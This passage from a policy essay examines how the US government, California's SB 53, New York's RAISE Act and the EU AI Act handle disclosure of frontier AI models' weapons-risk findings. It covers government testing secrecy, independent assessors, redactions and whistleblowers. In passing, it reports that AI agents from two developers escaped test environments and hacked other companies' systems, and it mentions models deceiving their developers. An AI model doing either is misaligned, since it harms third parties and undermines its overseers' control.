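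Starting with cyber capabilities is reasonable because thirty days of early access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview lets defenders find and fix some software flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Early access helps less with biology, where an agency can improve the model's filters in a month but cannot develop and distribute a vaccine. Still, this difference does not explain why the order leaves out biology altogether, particularly when the government already had a group that tests models for biological risks.

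### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. They said the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

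Two members of Congress, one from each party, objected in writing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 30 June. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes the full letter. Budd accepted that the NSA should assess threats to national security but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and developers, and pointed to CAISI's earlier work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

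Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. His letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), is mostly about Chinese models and whether CAISI was still reporting on their propaganda and censorship. He also asked why the administration had blocked CAISI's assessments and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He requested answers by 1 September. Neither letter mentions biological or nuclear weapons. Both men had other reasons for requesting the kind of publication that would be needed to make a judgment about weapons risk public.

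Khanna's letter also contains evidence that the halt was not total. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The US government thus published an unflattering result about a Chinese model a month after it reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its reviews. This is consistent with a government favoring its own companies, but there is also an innocent explanation, since anyone can download Kimi K3, and CAISI therefore needed no agreement with its developer and had no confidential access to protect. One report is also too little to establish a pattern.

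ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

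### The testing framework

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official announced that the administration had finalised the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not immediately provide the metrics or explain how the government would report results.

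Officials discussed the process for reviewing AI models before release with AI companies at the White House on 4 August. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), the review covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. This leaves out open-weight models, for which a warning about weapons risk before release matters most, because developers cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

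CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested it under freedom of information law and then sued. The government produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. The first page still showed that the White House science adviser and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the correspondence.

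The framework seems to have remained secret into the autumn. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, reviewed the order on 9 October and still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The secrecy of the framework is harder to defend than that of the benchmark, whose questions lose their value if they leak. A framework mostly describes a procedure, such as who submits a model, when, to whom, and what happens next. The large developers must know at least the outline, because they have to decide whether to take part. Smaller developers, members of Congress without special access, and the public don't know it.

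### Britain's institute and the American request to go first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading companies' models before release since the British government set it up in 2023. The companies take part voluntarily. AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, or roughly $80 million. AISI publishes some of its results, such as the assessment of Kimi K3, along with research on methods. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute issued technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in the testing of advanced models.

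AISI comes closest to being a government tester that both sees models early and tells the public something about them, but it depends on the companies' goodwill. If it embarrassed a developer, it might not receive the next model, and its staff presumably consider this when deciding what to publish.

In September 2026 it emerged that AISI's access to new models also depended on the US government's goodwill. Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico first reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them, as Stan recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that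 comes out", because the developers are American companies. The aim, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to some American organisations while it worked with the government on wider access. According to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to AISI.

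Anthropic published its weapons judgment on Mythos 5.1 without any outside assessment. AISI could have given a second opinion before release but did not get the chance. An American agency may have tested the model on biology, but if so, neither the agency nor Anthropic has published the agency's conclusions.

The American position was partly reasonable. If a model can find unknown flaws in software that American agencies use, each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal the model or learn what it found. A delay of a few weeks would also matter little to AISI if the release were delayed too. But releases go ahead anyway, and a British opinion given afterwards can only improve the safeguards or the next model.

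On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The reversal allowed this access but gave AISI no right to it. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), describes the change as a softer line on international safety work.

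### Is it enough to tell the government?

A developer that withholds a weapons finding from the public can say that officials have seen it, and for some findings that is a good answer. The questions in a classified benchmark might show which weaknesses worry the government most, and a developer that knew them could train its model to pass or fail. An assessment may also draw on intelligence about what a hostile group already has, which officials cannot publish without helping the group or exposing a source. And announcing a flaw in a model before anyone has fixed it helps attackers more than anyone else.

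These are reasons for classifying questions, methods and detailed results, and they apply to biology nearly as well as to hacking. They are much weaker reasons for classifying whether an agency tested a particular model for help with biological weapons, when it did so, and whether it agreed with the developer's conclusion.

Disclosure to officials can replace public disclosure only if the officials understand the finding, are willing to act on it, and have no reason of their own to keep quiet. Someone must also be able to check that they did their job.

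#### Expertise

The government's claim to expertise is strongest for nuclear weapons, because nobody outside it can legally hold the reference answers used to check a model's responses. Its claim is also good for biology, because officials know things about past weapons programmes and current suspects that a company's consultants do not.

Testers need to know about weapons, but they also have to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, which takes practice, computing power and stable staff. CAISI's staff, at least, has not been stable. The administration removed one director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency then became acting director. The centre has lost other staff as well.

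Executive Order 14409 did not fix this for nuclear and biological weapons. It gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, none of which is known for expertise in microbiology. Because the voluntary arrangements mostly give officials the models themselves, officials may have to rediscover in a few weeks what the developer learned from months of testing.

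#### Willingness to act

In 2026 the US government intervened in the release of AI models more forcefully than its stated policy would suggest.

| When | Models | What the government did | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Mythos Preview | Opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to another 70 organisations | National security, and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government too |
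| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Issued an export control directive, after which Anthropic withdrew both models | Hacking capabilities |
| June | GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to release it only to a small group of approved partners, which OpenAI did | Capabilities thought to be on a par with Mythos |
| September | New OpenAI and Anthropic models | Asked the companies to keep them from AISI until American agencies had tested them; reversed in October | Securing American systems first |

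Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported both June measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the limited launch was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo described in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI executives also pointed out that the voluntary framework did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* concluded that working with the government on a launch did not seem "all that voluntary" at the time.

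*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes press reports in July that officials were approving which companies got early access. An administration official disputed this, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. The statement matches the text of the order but is difficult to reconcile with the withdrawal of two models after a government directive.

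Officials can and do intervene, but none of the four interventions appears to have been about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. That could be because no model has warranted it, or because nobody has defined a level of biological capability at which the government would step in. If a developer privately reported tomorrow that a model had crossed CB-2, officials would have no published plan for responding. The timing of the strongest measure is not reassuring either, since the directive reached Anthropic only after Fable 5 had gone on public sale.

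#### Reasons for officials to keep quiet

The government is a customer of the companies it tests. The NSA was already using Mythos in the spring, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*, and under the June order its director decides which models qualify for special treatment. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it may prefer that others know little about what the best hacking model can do. The White House objected to wider access for Mythos Preview partly because it wanted enough computing power left for its own use.

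The administration also wants the industry to grow. Trump has praised AI for the "unbelievable growth" he expects from it. Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, warned against overregulation on 1 October and called for closer work with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). A published finding that a leading American model could help someone build a biological weapon would be awkward for both men. Some critics quoted in the Associated Press story fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the companies. Others think that a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money.

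There is no public sign that anyone has buried a finding, and an interest in silence is not evidence that someone has. Officials might also have a motive to exaggerate a finding. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If an administration in a dispute like that exaggerated a secret test result, the company would find it hard to rebut evidence it could not see or quote. Developers therefore have their own reason to want government findings made public.

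Of the four conditions, the government most clearly fails to meet this one. Even a tester with good people can be the wrong body to decide alone what the public hears if it also buys the product, promotes the industry and competes with foreign powers.

#### Who checks the officials

The United States already has ways to supervise secret work. Congress's intelligence committees oversee the NSA, inspectors general can investigate complaints, and judges can review classified documents in private. These bodies catch some abuses, but they have to know there is something to ask about, and few employ people who could tell a good biology test from a bad one.

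Little has been made public so far. Five months after the reported halt, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Protect Democracy's lawsuit had uncovered almost nothing by mid-September, though the group expected to agree a timetable for more documents. Its lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that more openness could prevent. She represents one side in the lawsuit, but her point about mistakes is hard to dispute. Anthropic discovered on a second look that its filters had been off for some traffic for eleven months, and a government tester can make an equally basic error.

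The White House has added checks on companies but not on itself. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. Its main steps are stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

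An outside auditor could be useful for weapons judgments if the job included asking whether the evidence supports the verdict. As described, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, and the reports go to the company's own board. On 9 October Trump's AI task force added that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This gives the government notice that something has gone wrong, but a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused is not an incident. (State laws and the European Union's AI Act give officials other powers to demand information.)

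### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a way to keep the benchmark secret without leaving the NSA to check its own work. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mainly objects that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. A federal agency funds each centre, and an outside body, often a university or nonprofit, runs it. The Federation suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have security clearances, secure buildings and contracts with the department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money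 from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. The US government handles cloud computing services similarly, with assessors testing them and agencies authorising them.

The Federation admits that another layer would take time and money, but considers both manageable. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that companies left out of the first group can see why.

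The proposal would improve on the current process but solve only part of the problem, because the centres are independent of the companies but not of the government. A laboratory that relies on the Defense Department for its budget may hesitate to contradict it, and the proposal does not give the assessors a right to publish. They could therefore catch an honest error by the NSA more easily than expose a deliberate omission.

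The four suggested centres also specialise in computing and defence, which suits a cyber benchmark. The same arrangement could cover nuclear and biological weapons with few changes. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, are already federally funded centres, as is the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland. One of them could examine how TRAINS tests a model on biology, or how the NNSA reached a nuclear result, without anyone needing a new clearance. But Livermore and Los Alamos do much of the NNSA's own work, so reviewers of a model's nuclear tests would have to come from a laboratory that had not taken part.

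A second paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), addresses how private evaluators are funded. The Federation notes that safety claims about AI now rest on tests by the company or by a contractor the company chose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. This would suit most biological tests, which involve no classified information, and evaluators funded this way would have less reason to fear displeasing a developer.

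Either kind of assessor would be more useful if allowed to issue a short public statement on each model. The statement could give the version tested, the subjects covered, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the assessor agreed with the developer's judgment. The STREAM standard already gives developers credit for such a statement when they show hazardous details to an independent body. Officials would have to commit, before they know the results, to issuing a statement for every model they test. If they published only when they agreed with the developer, people would infer from a missing statement that the model was dangerous, and officials would come under pressure to agree.

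## What the law requires developers to disclose

No US federal law requires developers to disclose their findings about weapons to anyone before releasing a model, and the testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The existing duties come from California, New York and the European Union. The two states mainly require developers to inform the public, while the EU mainly requires them to inform a regulator, in much more detail.

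### Where the three laws stand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties on weapons risk apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

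New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then rewrote it to match California's law more closely, and she signed the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that, unlike California's law, the act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, write further rules for AI developers.

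The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. These rules began to apply in August 2025. Most of the detail on weapons is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

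| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status, December 2026** | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| **Developers covered** | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Closely follows California | Over 10²⁵ operations, any revenue |
| **What they must write about weapons** | Summary of risk assessments and results, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Closely follows California | Full analysis of the same four kinds of risk |
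| **Who receives it** | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| **When** | By release | By release | By release, though the full report can follow within 15 working days |
| **Permitted redactions** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Appear to follow California | To the AI Office, only what national security law requires; more in the public summary |
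| **Who sees the full text** | No official routinely | Depends on the new office's rules | The AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, possibly $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The sources differ on New York's penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists a cap of $1 million per violation, while Hochul's December 2025 announcement listed penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

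Congress has not overridden either state law, although several politicians have tried to. President Trump issued an executive order on a national AI policy in December 2025, and the White House sent Congress recommendations in March 2026. The states kept legislating (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). A bipartisan House draft from June proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

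By December the leading proposals had changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Congress has not passed any of them.

### What California's definition covers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition is broader than Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, which leave out nuclear weapons. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for these risks, and one that omits nuclear weapons would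 look incomplete.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as that source, but not a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion also covers little troubleshooting advice, since a textbook rarely explains why a particular person's experiment failed.

For each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include these summaries in a system card. It must publish them even if it thinks its safeguards have made the risk immaterial, since the duty applies whatever the assessment's outcome.

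SB 53 mostly lets developers decide what a "summary" contains. It does not require them to report scores, the size of a comparison group or how they elicited the model's capabilities, so a report could comply with the law and do very badly under the STREAM standard. The main limit is that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

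Developers must also publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to their frameworks. If a company redefined a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, it would have to explain the change, but it might not disclose which models would have crossed the old threshold.

### The redaction clauses

Under California's SB 53, a developer may make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The name of an obscure pathogen would fall under public safety, and a classified nuclear finding under national security. Anthropic's own list of grounds for redaction also includes confidential business information and contracts. SB 53 includes neither, so a developer can't justify a redaction under the law merely by saying that it promised a consultancy confidentiality.

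The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. A note such as "We removed the names of two pathogens for public safety" would do this well. But the law sets no minimum standard for the description, a weakness Hattingh also found in all four state bills he examined in 2025. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. That should be long enough for an investigator to read it after an attack, when the model may have been off the market for years.

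These rules apply only when a developer removes something from a document it publishes. If a developer leaves two experts' doubts out of its summary, SB 53 does not require it to mark the omission or keep the experts' comments.

Officials do not routinely receive the full text either. Of the bills Hattingh compared, California's was the only one that gave no official a specific right to request it. The state's attorney general has general powers to demand documents in an investigation, but needs a reason to open one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to manage risks while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. (One co-author now works for the California office that receives developers' reports, and another works for Anthropic.) For weapons judgments, the law relies much more on trust than on verification, because officials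 start with the same redacted summary as everyone else.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need the summaries. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, as are reports of safety incidents and reports from employees. The law lets officials forward incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries about internal use. It is therefore unclear whether the office could pass a summary containing a worrying judgment about biological weapons to a federal agency that employs biologists.

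New York's clause seems to follow California's. The 2025 bill let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request the full text, and the new office could restore similar access through its rules. New York's freedom of information law already exempts trade secrets and information that could endanger someone's life.

In the EU, by contrast, a company that signed the Code gives a complete "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company can redact only what national security laws require. It therefore can't withhold a test method as a trade secret or a pathogen's name as an information hazard, but it would leave out results that the American government has classified. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, and the EU's law on access to documents lets the Commission refuse to release documents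 if doing so would harm public security or commercial interests.

The public gets less information under the EU's Code than under California's law. Companies promise to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards, and the Code does not require them to show where they removed it.

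### Ten days before release

Suppose a large developer concludes on 5 January 2027 that its new model could help a novice make a known pathogen, but that the safeguards are good enough. It plans to release the model in America and Europe on 15 January. It has signed the EU's Code, and all three laws apply.

| Date | What the public learns | What regulators learn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Nothing | Nothing about the judgment, though the Commission should already know that the model exists |
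| 15 January | A summary of the risk assessment and its results | The AI Office gets the full report or an interim one; American officials can read the public summary |
| By 5 February | Possibly a European summary | The AI Office has the full report |
| Next quarterly report | Nothing more | California's emergency office gets a summary of any risk from internal use |

The developer has no duty to tell anyone on 5 January, because a judgment that a model is dangerous isn't an incident under any of these laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident requires an injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the danger. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's definition in almost the same words. The deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days in California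 and 72 hours in New York, therefore don't start. The Commission knows about the model only because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold.

On 15 January the developer could publish, "The model reached our threshold for help with known pathogens, and we consider the remaining risk low because of our safeguards." Readers would then have most of what they need. The developer could instead write, "We assessed catastrophic risk under our framework and found it acceptable." This is also true, but it hides the finding about capability. A court would have to decide whether it is misleading enough to break California's law. A cautious lawyer would recommend the first sentence, because the developer must also summarise the steps it took under its published framework, and readers may infer from those steps that the model crossed the threshold.

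The AI Office would learn far more. In its Model Report, the company has to justify its decision to go ahead, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision. If two of five outside experts had disagreed, European officials would have a good chance of finding out, while Californians might read only that the company had consulted experts. But the AI Office may not receive the report until the day of release, which is too late for anyone to strengthen a filter before the public starts using the model. If the office accepts an interim version, it may wait another 15 working days for the rest.

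California's SB 53 counts a model as deployed once any third party can use it, unless the third party is mainly developing or evaluating it. A release to a few dozen selected companies would therefore require the same public report as a wider launch. If the developer kept the model for its own staff, it would not have to disclose anything to the public, and California's emergency office would get only the quarterly summary.

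If the developer moved the whole schedule forward a month and released the model in December 2026, New York's act would not yet apply.

### Employees who disagree

An employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could report this during those ten days, when the developer could still delay the release. SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025) adds whistleblower protections for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

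That test suits disputes about weapons risk because the employee does not have to show that the company lied. A biologist on the safety team who had seen people get past the filters would probably qualify. A software engineer in another department who read the results might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 clearly protects an employee who takes a doubt to the attorney general, but its list of protected recipients does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. An employee who raises a doubt with the outside specialist best able to judge it may therefore have no protection under this law. The omission matters because OpenAI's firings in October 2026 followed a dispute about how staff had communicated with METR.

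New York's act has no section about employees who report concerns, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The state's general labour law does protect workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors as well as employees, and people who meet its conditions can disclose trade secrets. They can go public if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent. However, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the law, and it is doubtful how much the directive would help someone whose contract and office are in San Francisco.

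### Enforcement

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 during its first eleven months. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025), which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer and about 0.003% for one with revenue of $30 billion. The EU could fine the latter company $900 million. A Californian case would hurt a developer mainly through bad publicity and the documents it would have to produce.

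The European Commission can do much more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. The two companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

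One of the legal arguments could affect judgments about weapons risk, even though those investigations would not be about weapons. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts testing before release outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to demand the results of a test for weapons risk until the developer puts the model on the market. Otherwise, it could ask questions during the ten days when the answers would be most useful.

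### Two proposals for going further

Anthropic published a framework for governments in June 2026. It would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and would let them redact it on much the same grounds as SB 53 does. But it adds a test that the public version as a whole should let readers "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the company's information. This would deal with the biggest gap in SB 53, because a company could fail the test by omitting information as well as by redacting it.

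Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, test the most capable models and publish a review. The evaluator would have to address whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they concealed anything important. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models if a company skipped these steps, or if the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

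The framework would require less on nuclear and chemical weapons than California already does. Its testing and publishing duties cover biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic would accept a federal law that replaced state rules on testing for catastrophic risk, as long as the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. Such a law could end developers' duty under California law to report on nuclear weapons.

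*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author, proposed a system closer to the regulation of nuclear plants. Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree within six months on a public scale of hazard levels for AI. Each level would have required safeguards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The scale would cover all weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear and chemical weapons.

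Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models, and check the safeguards during each model's development. Defence contractors would also have to tell the government about known risks and the limits of their tests. Companies that knowingly hid a serious risk could be liable for the resulting harm.

A common scale would stop companies from redefining their own thresholds, which neither Anthropic's framework nor SB 53 prevents. But the November framework would make only the scale public. It does not require the government or the company to publish a model's level, the examiners' findings or any disagreement between them.

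The two proposals would handle the January case differently. Under the November framework, an on-site examiner could learn of the judgment on 5 January and object before the release, but the public might never hear about the objection. The evaluator in Anthropic's proposal could tell the public everything except confidential details, but would be reviewing the company's latest risk report and might not publish for months. Requiring on-site examiners to issue a short public statement for each release would combine the early access of the first proposal with the public disclosure of the second.

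Congress is now considering parts of both ideas. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. Most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long wait at the current pace of releases. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations for testing. The MONITOR Act would also require a licence for each advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards.

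### Cost, security and innovation

Londono (2026), writing about a different federal proposal in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, argues that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and that Congress should replace it with a single statute. Developers do face different computing limits, deadlines and regulators, but much of the work overlaps for a weapons judgment. A company that has written a full Model Report for the EU could produce California's summary from it in a few days, and SB 53 already accepts a system card. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU's Code, is free to copy. California also exempts smaller companies from the main duties.

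Banning misleading statements also makes candour legally risky. If any sentence about weapons might later count as misleading, lawyers will shorten the section until little is left to dispute. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces this risk, but a company may still decide that a vague summary is safer than a frank one.

The security objection is strongest against the proposals that give outsiders the most access. Examiners with full access to models would be obvious targets for foreign spies, and an office that stores complete reports from every leading developer would be an even better target. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would have to protect the information they receive as strictly as its danger warrants. Companies could also let reviewers read the most hazardous pages on site without taking copies.

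A licence requirement or an examiner's veto can slow innovation by delaying a model's release, but a duty to publish on the day of release does not. A delay of a few weeks may be worthwhile for a model that helps novices make pathogens, but it is much harder to justify if the examiners are just short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that a plan from OpenAI depends on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to develop. The institute worries most that Congress might override state laws before building the replacement.

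In 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring outside safety auditors, according to the California State Senate. A White House task force has also told leading developers to hire external auditors by 31 December. These auditors will have to start work before there is any agreement on how to audit a developer's judgment about weapons risk well.

The opposite objection is that disclosure achieves too little. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They are right that a company can publish an alarming conclusion and release the model anyway. But an examiner who enforces a standard also needs to know what the developer found. California could improve disclosure now, without creating a new agency, by requiring every summary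 to state whether the model crossed each weapons threshold, whether the developer ruled the capability out or only failed to find it, and how many of the experts it consulted disagreed.
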